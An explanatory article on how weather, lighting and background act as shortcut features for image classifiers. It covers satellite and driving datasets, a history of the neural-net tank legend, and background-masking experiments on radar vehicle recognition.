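# Weather and lighting as shortcut features in satellite, aerial and driving perception

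## How weather and light can stand in for the object

Image recognition software assigns labels to pictures, such as forest or farmland for a satellite image, or pedestrian or empty road for the view from a car. Nearly all such systems learn from labelled examples, and every outdoor example is affected by its acquisition conditions (the weather, season, time of day, position of the sun and viewing angle). If these conditions correlate with the labels, a system can get the right answer from the sky, the shadows or the colour of the leaves, and it will make mistakes when that correlation no longer holds. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the trained system relies on, even though it is not what the task is about. The usual example is a military tank detector that supposedly sorted its photographs by the weather, a story that *How to avoid machine learning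 pitfalls* (2021) recounts as a legend.

### Training and testing

The learner is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it an image, compare its output with a label attached by a person, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times over the whole collection of images. A classifier assigns one or more labels to the whole image. A detector also marks where each object is and gives each detection a score, and the engineer chooses the score above which a detection counts. The training data contains only images and labels, with no definition of a tank or a pedestrian, so the network can learn to use any feature that reduces the error.

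Engineers usually test a network on images chosen at random from the collection and set aside before training. This random held-out split reveals whether a network has merely memorised its training pictures, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the test images share the collection's accidental patterns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned to use location. Location, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original images, so testing on similar images cannot show which of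 these a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the random split but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

Before the final test, engineers often train several candidate networks and keep the one that scores best on a held-out portion of the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this portion often contains the same misleading correlations as the training images, so high scores persist until deployment. Selection may well favour a candidate that relies on these correlations more than the others do.

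### Hidden, unfamiliar or predictive

Weather and lighting can interfere with recognition in three ways. First, darkness, glare, fog or rain may hide the object from the sensor, which is signal loss. Second, the object may be visible but look unlike anything in the training images, as a snow-covered field does to a network trained only on summer fields. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Third, the weather or lighting may predict the label, and the model may use it. Only the third is a shortcut, and only the third raises the score on a random held-out split.

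Lost signal and unfamiliar conditions can both lower a classifier's scores under cloud, and their effects are hard to separate. In *CBEN*, Stricker, Iwamura and Kise (2026) tested land-cover classifiers trained on clear-sky optical images together with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which supplies its own illumination and works through cloud and at night. On cloudy images, average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks correct labels above wrong ones, fell by 23 to 33 percentage points. Cloud hid the ground in the optical images, but the radar input was intact, and training the same methods with cloudy images raised their scores under cloud by 17 to 29 points. A good part of the original loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, since the input still contained usable information. The result can be explained without assuming that cloud predicts one kind of land cover over another.

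A formula from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, shows where a shortcut enters. They split a classifier's prediction into three factors, here in words:

P(label | image) = [P(object evidence | label) / P(object evidence)] × [P(condition | label, object evidence) / P(condition | object evidence)] × P(label)

The left-hand factor is the evidence from the object itself, and the right-hand factor is how common the label is. The middle factor equals 1 if the weather is unrelated to the label, so the weather does not affect the prediction. If fog is associated with one label in training, the factor rises above 1 for that label and shifts the prediction toward it. Yang and colleagues separately treat conditions that are rare in the training data and conditions that are missing from it. Both are distribution shifts without a shortcut. Their scheme does not cover signal loss,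 because they assume that the object evidence stays the same between training and use, which is not true in fog.

### Where the link comes from

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Scheduling is the simplest way to create the second kind. If a team photographs vehicles when they are available and the empty terrain on another day, each class of picture shows the weather at the time it was taken.

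Satellite collections acquire a subtler bias when their compilers discard cloudy scenes, which is standard practice. Stricker and colleagues note that clouds cover about 55% of the land at any moment. For *Major TOM* (2024), a very large collection of images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, the compilers ranked the scenes within a randomly chosen four-month window from least to most cloudy and kept only those with less than 25% cloud cover. More than half of the images in the collection have no cloud at all. Stricker and colleagues give a reasonable argument for excluding clouds: they carry no information about the land beneath them, so a network trained on optical images alone cannot learn false associations from clouds it never sees.

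However, filtering out cloudy images can leave a dataset unbalanced by season. For *BigEarthNet*, Sumbul, Charfuelan and colleagues (2019) assembled 590,326 image patches from ten European countries, all from scenes with under 1% cloud. They wanted images of every location in every season but could not get them because winter is cloudier. Winter supplied 117,156 patches and spring 189,276. They then inspected the patches by eye and flagged 70,987 as wholly covered by snow, cloud or cloud shadow. The later *BigEarthNet Dataset with A New Class-Nomenclature for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2020) gives lower seasonal counts, including 72,877 for winter and 175,937 for spring, and the total drop across all four seasons almost exactly matches the number of flagged patches. If the counts fell because the flagged patches were removed, the clean-up took out 38% of the winter images and 7%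 of the spring ones.

A model could learn a shortcut from an uneven mix of seasons if the missing winter images were mostly of certain land covers, such as northern conifer forest, because a low sun would then make those labels less likely. Seasonal totals alone cannot show whether this happened. But Sumbul and colleagues split their images at random into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets, so any such link would also be in the test images.

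A satellite's orbit can also link lighting to the label. Sentinel-2 passes overhead at 10:30 in the morning, local solar time, which the European Space Agency (ESA) chose as a compromise between good sunlight and little cloud. The fixed time keeps the light consistent from one pass to the next, as intended, but it also means that the sun's height depends mostly on the date and latitude, so the length of a shadow provides some information about both. If a dataset's compiler takes one class of image from a morning satellite and another from an afternoon one, a model can use the shadows to predict the label.

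Other links between weather or light and the object come from the world rather than from how the data was collected. Fewer people are out on foot at three in the morning than at noon, so in a representative sample of driving footage, a larger share of night scenes than day scenes will have no pedestrians.

### A thousand photographs

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 500 show a tank and 500 do not. The weather is cloudy in 450 of the tank photographs and 50 of the others. A classifier that labels every cloudy photograph "tank" and every other photograph "no tank" would be right on 900 of the 1,000 without using any information about the vehicle.

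| Group | Photographs | Answer under the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 450 | tank | 100% |
| Tank, clear | 50 | no tank | 0% |
| No tank, cloudy | 50 | tank | 0% |
| No tank, clear | 450 | no tank | 100% |

The rule is right on 900 photographs, or 90%. A random held-out split of 200 would contain roughly 90, 10, 10 and 90 photographs from the four rows, so the rule would again score about 90%. Where weather and tanks are unrelated and half the photographs still show a tank, the rule scores 50%, no better than chance.

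Each row is a group, meaning all images that share one label and one condition. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here it is zero, although average accuracy is 90%. Real networks rarely rely on a shortcut so completely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land. Most backgrounds matched the bird, and only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but scored 60.0% in its worst group. It had fitted every training image, including those 56, without learning much about the birds themselves.

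*Data AUDIT* (2023) measures how much an attribute A tells us about the label Y using mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. With an even split between tank and no tank, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing the weather reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the weather provides 0.53 bits of information about the label.

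The same figures show why a network might not use the tank itself at all. In these photographs a cloudy sky multiplies the odds of a tank by nine and a clear sky divides them by nine. Suppose the network can also detect the vehicle's shape, but shape alone gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whatever the weather, which is evidence of four to one. "No tank" is then still the better guess for a tank-like shape under a clear sky, and "tank" is still the better guess for a shape unlike a tank under a cloudy sky, so shape never changes the answer. If shape were right 95% of the time, or nineteen to one, it would outweigh the weather whenever the two disagreed.

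The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* reports that networks tend to learn the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Training can make this worse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network for which the real pattern is a combination of two inputs and the false one is a simple trend. As training proceeds, the false feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it, and it is certain to dominate when the false correlation is at its strongest. The theorem does not cover large vision networks, but it suggests that a network may fail to learn even a clearly visible object.

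### When the weather is fair evidence

A model that maps crops should use the season, because the same field looks different in April and August, and the date helps identify the crop. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that disregards sex may perform worse. Researchers dispute which context a model can legitimately use, and existing definitions differ on exactly the cases that matter in driving.

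*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, but carries none in deployment. Cloud in the tank photographs meets this definition, but darkness in pedestrian detection does not, because streets will still be emptier at night in deployment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead counts any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Darkness qualifies under this definition because the task is to determine whether there is a person in the particular scene.

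The disagreement is general. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises, 36% to whether it is relevant, and only 4% to causation. They fairly object that researchers in the largest group rarely specify which data a correlation should generalise to.

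The broader definition is more useful for driving. A detector that uses darkness as evidence of an empty road may be more accurate on average but more likely to miss the pedestrians who are out at night. If designers want the system to account for how rare pedestrians are at three in the morning, they can put that figure explicitly in the decision-making component, where engineers can inspect and change it, and leave the detector to identify what is in the image.

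### Presence, use and harm

Even if a weather or lighting cue is in the data, the model may not use it, and even if the model uses it, that may not cause errors after deployment. Each of these has to be established separately.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) divides the presence of a shortcut into utility, which is how well an attribute predicts the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. In a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, the year of collection had the highest utility of the attributes measured and was also easy to detect. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no measurable utility, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis. The same audit would work for outdoor images, using acquisition metadata such as timestamp, sun elevation or cloud cover. It ranks possible shortcuts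 before anyone trains a model, but experts still have to decide which of them are legitimate predictors.

Showing that a model uses a feature takes more evidence than showing that it encodes the feature. In Brown and colleagues' dermatology data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients. But when they trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the disparity between age groups did not change systematically, and they concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause.

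Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, warn that comparing outcomes across groups can fail to reveal that a model relied on irrelevant features. Their test compares a training run that leaves out all of a hospital's images with one that leaves out only one class from that hospital. If the second run produces more errors on the missing class, even though the model had more data from that hospital, the model has probably been relying on features that identify the hospital. The same test could be run with winter images in place of the hospital's.

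The harm from relying on weather depends as much on the conditions where the model is used as on the model itself. A model may rely on cloud for years without a visible error, as long as cloud and the label continue to occur together.

### A hundred pedestrians in the dark

A second invented example shows how to tell signal loss from a shortcut. A tester runs a detector on 100 scenes with a pedestrian and 100 without one by day, then on the same number of each by night. By day, the detector finds 90 of the pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms. The table compares these daytime results with two possible sets of nighttime results.

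| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 | 10 | 90% | 2.56 |
| Night, signal loss | 75 | 25 | 75% | 1.35 |
| Night, "dark means empty" | 75 | 3 | 86% | 2.56 |

Misses rise from 10 to 25 on both nights, so a tester needs to count false alarms in empty scenes to tell the two apart. If darkness hides people, the detector also mistakes more shadows and posts for people. If the detector has learned that dark scenes are empty, it reports people less often, so hits and false alarms both fall. The test needs enough scenes to show this difference reliably. With 100 scenes, chance could just about explain the difference between 10 false alarms and 3, but not the difference between 25 and 3.

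The last column is sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. Suppose the detector gives every scene a pedestrian score. Scores for scenes with a pedestrian cluster around one value and scores for empty scenes around a lower one, and d′ is the distance between the two centres in units of their spread. It equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted to positions on a bell curve, which by day gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Signal loss lowers d′ by bringing the two clusters closer together, whereas the shortcut leaves d′ unchanged and shifts the score needed to report a pedestrian.

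On a real night, poor visibility and a lower expectation of pedestrians may occur together, and their effects compound. The bar in the bottom row is where an ideal detector would put it after learning from data in which about 18% of night scenes contain a pedestrian, against half of day scenes. With that expectation and a d′ reduced to 1.35, a detector finds only 32 of the 100 pedestrians, with 3 false alarms. Each effect alone removes 15 hits, but together they remove 58, because the detector's answer depends more on the cue when the image contains less information about the person. A tester who looked only at the 3 false alarms would blame the shortcut and overlook the effect of darkness, which appears as a lower d′.

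Few false alarms don't prove that the detector learned to link darkness with empty roads either, because dim images might lower every score the network produces, whether or not a pedestrian is present. That would produce the bottom row of the table without any correlation in the training data. To test which explanation is right, an engineer can retrain the detector on data in which pedestrians are as common by night as by day. If it then finds about 90 pedestrians in the dark and raises about 10 false alarms, it had learned from the old data to expect an empty road at night.

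## The tank story and what the record shows

In the best-known version of the tank story, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a wood without tanks and then with them, train the network on some of the pictures, and find that it sorts the rest correctly. They take more pictures in the same wood to make sure, and the network cannot tell which ones show tanks. Eventually someone notices that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

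The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published this version in their 1992 essay "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". They called it a "legend" and gave no source. Jeff Kaufman noticed in his blog post *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, from the same year, repeats the story in very similar words but drops "legend". The writer Gwern Branwen looked for an original and instead found about two dozen retellings, which make up much of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Branwen concludes that the events probably never happened and that the Dreyfus version established the story in print.

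### How the versions disagree

Versions of the tank story are set in the 1960s, the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War. The network is trained to detect hidden tanks, or to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The cue also varies. In a 2012 textbook by Blay Whitby, it is the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch. In the version AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, one set of pictures was slightly darker because someone had developed two rolls of film differently, and the weather played no part.

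Even the weather paired with the tanks changed between versions. In the Dreyfus version, and in others from 1994 and 1997, the tanks were in sunshine. Fraser (1998) put them under cloud, as did most later writers who described hidden tanks.

The contradictions between versions do not prove the tank story false, because people garble true stories too. The lack of a source is stronger evidence against it, since no one who tells the story names a laboratory, a report or anyone who took part. Minsky gives particulars about a similar mistake with musical scores, but places the tanks only at "one of our research institutions".

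The ending also fits the explanation badly. In Fraser's version, the Pentagon commissions new photographs, half of them with tanks, and the results are "completely random". A network that responded only to the sky would give the same answer to every photograph taken on one day, and over several days its answers would follow the weather. If "random" only means that half the answers were right, it is odd that nobody spotted the pattern for a long time. The version in a 2002 lecture at Rice University is more consistent, because its robot tanks do nothing in sunshine and fire wildly under cloud.

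### A question from the audience

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose Los Angeles company worked on image processing in the early 1960s, described a possible origin of the story in a 2013 email to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin recalled standing up and saying that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

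Fredkin did not say that anyone checked. Branwen infers from this that nobody ever confirmed the idea, since Fredkin would probably have heard about a confirmation and mentioned it. On this account, people repeated a good question until they took it for a finding, and then invented a failed trial to support it.

The reconstruction is plausible, but it depends on one short email about an event fifty years earlier. The tanks are in the sun in both Fredkin's account and the earliest printed versions, which suggests a common origin. But those versions had been circulating for two decades by 2013 and could have shaped his memory.

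### The Philco tank detector

Branwen's candidate for the talk is a project at the electronics company Philco, which Kanal and Randall (1964) described in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis*. Nilsson (2010), in a history of AI, explains how the system worked. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Army tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York. The Philco team took small sections of the film, some of which showed an M-48 tank in a standard position. They enhanced the edges and reduced each section to a grid of ones and zeros, which they divided into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 cells. For each block, they calculated the linear boundary that best separated 50 images with tanks from 50 of plain terrain. An image's score was the number of blocks that fell on the tank side of their boundaries.

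On 50 new tank images and 50 new terrain images, every tank image scored 11 or more and every terrain image 7 or less, so a cut-off between those values sorts all 100 correctly. A system that relied on lighting could also produce that result if the lighting differed between tanks and terrain in the same way in the training and test images. But if the terrain samples came from the same negatives as the tanks, as Nilsson's description suggests, both classes had much the same lighting and there was no such difference to learn.

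The edge enhancement is further evidence against Fredkin's explanation. It used an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its surroundings. In the simplest digital form, with the four nearest neighbours,

L = (up + down + left + right) − 4 × centre

For a point of brightness 90 with neighbours of 60, 60, 60 and 90, L is the sum of the neighbours minus four times the point's brightness, or 270 − 360 = −90. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 50, L is 470 − 560, which is still −90, because a uniform change in brightness cancels out. Branwen quotes a 1962 Philco report stating that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so the team knew about the problem before the 1964 talk.

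However, the Laplacian does not remove every effect of the weather. If sunshine doubles all the values in the example, L also doubles, to −180. A system that writes a 1 wherever L is above 100 or below −100 would then record an edge that it missed under dull light. Shadows also add edges. The preprocessing therefore rules out a detector that separates bright pictures from dim ones, as Fredkin proposed, but not one that separates woods with shadows from woods without them, as in the Dreyfus version. Branwen writes that the project could not have had the problem in the story, but the Laplacian alone does not justify that claim. The source of the film is better evidence, because thick cloud below a U-2 would have hidden the ground and any tanks on it.

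The Philco engineers also set a stricter standard than the researchers in the story. In a 1968 paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Harley, Kanal and Randall worked out what a useful detector would have to achieve. Searching a million positions in a photograph, at 60 orientations, for 100 kinds of target gives six billion chances of a false alarm, and they wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 photographs. They remarked that results of "90, 95, or even 99.9 percent correct recognition" usually show that a technique does not suit the problem. They calculated that confirming the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence would require a system to process about 300 photographs of empty ground without a false alarm, a test that a system detecting sunlight instead of tanks would fail at the first sunny photograph.

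Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to another group. He did not mention a failure. Classification would also have kept a failure out of print, so the absence of a reported failure is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an open project.

It is also uncertain whether Fredkin was talking about Philco. Nilsson records that Kanal and Randall spoke in Los Angeles in August 1964, which fits the place and roughly the date. But a "random net" that learns by training sounds more like a perceptron, an early neural network, than like Philco's system. Kanal said that system's weights came from statistical estimates, not repeated training. Others were working on the same problem. The Stanford Research Institute tried its MINOS learning machines on tanks in aerial photographs, and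 *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) covers "tanks-versus-background" experiments with another learning program.

### Would it happen to a modern network?

Branwen also argues that a network trained by the normal methods of 2017 would be very unlikely to fail this way, and that the story exaggerates the danger of biased data. Several of the reasons concern the picture's overall brightness and are less convincing for other cues.

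One reason is normalisation, which rescales the pixel values before training. Suppose that sunny pictures have an average brightness of 150 and cloudy ones 100. If the engineer subtracts each picture's own average, both averages become zero and the brightness cue is gone. If the engineer instead subtracts the average of the whole collection, say 125, and divides by a spread of 50, the sunny pictures average +0.5 and the cloudy ones −0.5, as easy to separate as before. Both procedures are common, and neither changes the length of shadows.

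Augmentation alters the training pictures at random so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Random brightness changes of up to 20 units would spread the sunny pictures over 130 to 170 and the cloudy ones over 80 to 120, so the two ranges still would not overlap. Large enough changes would make them overlap. Mirroring the pictures mixes leftward and rightward shadows, which might defeat the morning-and-afternoon cue in Whitby's version, but it does not change the length of the shadows.

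Image networks also respond more readily to edges and shapes than to averages, and engineers usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs. Branwen reasons that further training would not easily make such a network drop the features it has learned and rely on brightness alone. That seems right for brightness, but snow, wet tarmac and bare branches also have edges and textures, which a pretrained network can probably learn to use quickly. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on waterbirds two years later readily used water and land backgrounds.

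A shortcut based on shadows would also be harder to detect than one based on brightness, because a shadow lies right beside the vehicle that casts it. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affect the answer, and for a brightness detector it would look like noise spread over the whole picture. A heatmap centred on the tank and its shadow would look reassuring. A network could not outline the tank from brightness, but it could use the shadow to put a box in roughly the right place.

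To gauge how common the problem is, Branwen cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which the performance of a car classifier trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on another. Branwen takes it as mildly good news that performance did not collapse. The drop is still more than a third, however, and the comparison does not separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of cars that simply looked unfamiliar.

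Branwen also expects biased data to become less of a problem in a system that keeps learning, because the system's errors become new training examples. This works only if someone notices the errors and labels them. When a detector misses a tank or a pedestrian, the log may contain no record of the error.

The same essay describes a real case that closely resembles the legend. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time, so each class had its own session, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This supports Branwen's point that modern tools can catch the mistake, but it also shows that an expert who knew the tank story could still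 make it. Researchers have since measured shortcuts in real images of military vehicles.

### The wolf and the husky

A similar story concerns a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Unlike the tank detector, this classifier existed, but as Branwen points out, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They built it in 2016 to test whether people could recognise an untrustworthy classifier from the explanations produced by LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an image that led to a classifier's answer. After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow as the cue, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially.

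By the following year, a blog post was presenting the experiment as a case of a network going wrong by accident. This experiment is good evidence that a classifier can use snow and that an explanation can help people notice when it does. Because the researchers planted the cue themselves, the experiment provides no evidence about how often this happens by accident.

### The uses of an unverified story

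Fraser wrote that the tank story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". He is right when the story is used to explain the mechanism, since invented photographs would explain it just as well. The story is also a reasonable source of hypotheses. Anyone at Fredkin's meeting could have tested his suggestion with a photograph of the empty field in sunshine.

Whether the tank story is true matters to anyone who wants to know how common or serious the problem is. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the tank classifier as an incident, and one of the reports attached to the entry is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. A researcher who counted entries to estimate how often such systems fail would include an event that probably never happened.

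Fredkin's recollection is some evidence that a lighting cue was present in one set of pictures, because he says he could see the difference. He only guessed that the net used the cue, and he mentioned no later errors. The Dreyfus version adds that the net did use the cue and later failed, with no evidence for either claim. A teacher who wants a true example can use Dietterich's insects, because Dietterich described the mistake himself and a heatmap showed what the classifier was using.

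## Tests that hide the object

Dietterich could have found the bubbles without a heatmap by blanking out the insect in every photograph and training a new classifier on what was left. This background-only control measures how well a model can guess the label without the object. A metadata-only control gives the model only recorded values, such as the time and viewing angle, and no image. If nothing except the object predicts the label, accuracy in either test should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes.

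If a model trained only on backgrounds scores well above chance, that proves the backgrounds contain a usable cue. It doesn't prove that a model trained on complete images uses the cue, because the background-only model had no other information to use. The fullest results come from radar images of vehicles, which researchers have tested this way since 2004.

### Radar images without the vehicle

MSTAR, a public collection of SAR images from the 1990s showing ten military vehicles on grassland, is still the usual test for radar vehicle recognition. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of its test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much of that accuracy remains without the vehicle.

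Shaya placed a square over the vehicle in each training and test image and set every pixel inside it to zero. The square was the same size in every image, so the vehicle's size could not be inferred from it. Shaya also rescaled the brightness of each image using only the visible pixels, which prevents a very bright vehicle from affecting the apparent brightness of its surroundings. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained it three times for each test, with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

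The MSTAR images were 128 pixels on each side, so covering the center with a 96-pixel square left only a 16-pixel border of ground visible. The network classified the vehicle correctly from that border 73.3% of the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) intended the dataset in *ATRNet-STAR* to be a larger, harder replacement for MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil), and they contrast it with MSTAR's "pseudo-correlation between target and background". Its standard test still uses a random held-out split, on which Shaya's network scored 63.3% with the vehicle hidden, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

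The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centered in the image, so the square's position might itself be a clue. To check, Shaya trained a network only on a map of which pixels the square covered. It scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
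| Everything outside the square | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Only the position of the square | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The square separates vehicle from ground only roughly. On ATRNet-STAR it is 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle is 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" image is still ground. Part of the vehicle's radar shadow can also remain visible when the square hides the vehicle. The shadow is the strip behind an object that the beam cannot reach, and on flat ground

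shadow length = height / tan(depression angle),

where the depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar is looking. At 15°, a lorry three metres tall casts a shadow 11 metres long, and the square reaches only about 5 or 6 metres from the lorry's centre. Shadows are informative: Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network scored 77.0% on MSTAR from the shadow alone. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from the vehicle after all. Shadows are a less likely explanation for the MSTAR result, because widening the square from 64 to 96 pixels should have hidden much more of them, yet accuracy only fell from 74.9% to 73.3%.

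### Why the ground gives the vehicle away

One explanation is contrast. Radar engineers call the reflections from everything around the target clutter, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated a signal-to-clutter ratio for each MSTAR class:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of target / average brightness of clutter)

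In the training images, the contrast between a vehicle and the ground around it ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70 troop carrier to 16.7 for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The BTR-70 is therefore about 2.9 times as bright as the ground, and the ZSU-23-4 about 6.9 times. Each class's contrast differs by at most 0.7 decibels between the training and test images, so a network could narrow down the vehicle type from contrast alone and still do well on the test.

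Li and colleagues then removed this pattern. They brightened or darkened the clutter so that each image's ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels, and compared how much the clutter contributed to the networks' answers with and without the change. Their measure was the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages the effect of adding a region over every order in which the regions could be added. With three regions, clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S), the value for clutter is

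φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible, and ∅ means that none are.

The clutter's share of the total fell from 36% to 7% in A-ConvNet, a small network with 0.3 million parameters, but only from 50% to 45% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has 27.8 million. Li and colleagues infer that large networks also learn the texture of the ground, which a change in brightness doesn't alter. Their eight networks differed in design as well as size, so size may not fully explain the difference.

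Shaya's results also suggest that the network used the texture of the ground. With the vehicle hidden, the network cannot compare it with the ground, and rescaling each image from its visible pixels removes most differences in overall brightness. The signal-to-clutter ratio therefore cannot explain the 73.3%. People outside the original project cannot say why the texture differed between vehicles, because the relevant details of the MSTAR collection are not public. Li and colleagues mention that the height, sparseness and water content of the vegetation could affect it.

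A simpler cause is likely in ATRNet-STAR, where a network could score well just by remembering places. A drone flew around vehicles parked in each scene, and Liu and colleagues write that they did not move the vehicles often because of the time and cost. Each type of vehicle would then have its own few patches of ground. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), and the random split can put one version in training and another in the test, which makes those patches easy to recognise. If the split and Shaya's sampling both treated every image separately, about two-thirds of the test images had another version of the same view in the training set.

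### From an available cue to a harmful one

An older design trains a network on whole images and hides part of the image only at test time. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter in the MSTAR test images. According to Shaya, their network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle.

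That is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the network had never seen a blacked-out region in training, and the unfamiliarity alone could have lowered its accuracy a lot. Shaya's networks trained only on the square around the vehicle and scored 98.5%, so a network does not need the wider background if it has learned without it. Li and colleagues filled the missing regions with noise, so their Shapley values have the same weakness as Belloni's test.

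Heatmaps have not settled whether networks trained on MSTAR rely on the target or the clutter. Heiligers and Huizing found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes, whereas *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) concluded that an MSTAR network used the target and that clutter played no role. Both findings may be correct, since they concern different networks.

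Changing the ground is a more convincing test. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images. ATRNet-STAR has an official test that changes the whole scene. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil, then must recognise the same vehicle types in the city, at the factory and in woodland. With whole images, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. When it trained and tested only on the square around the vehicle, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes, with a higher score in all three.

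The surroundings therefore helped in the training scenes but hurt in the new ones. With the vehicle hidden, accuracy was 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones, as one would expect if the network had learned particular pieces of ground. The eight-point loss is only a rough measure of the harm from the shortcut. It could be too high, because reflections from unfamiliar buildings could cause errors even in a network that had never linked the ground to the vehicle, or too low, because the square still contains a good deal of ground.

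Either way, the wider background accounts for only a small part of the drop from 96.8% to 22.8%, because the network that saw only the square also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Blaming the whole drop on a shortcut would be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that trees and buildings can block the beam or overlay their own reflections on the vehicle, and both are forms of signal loss.

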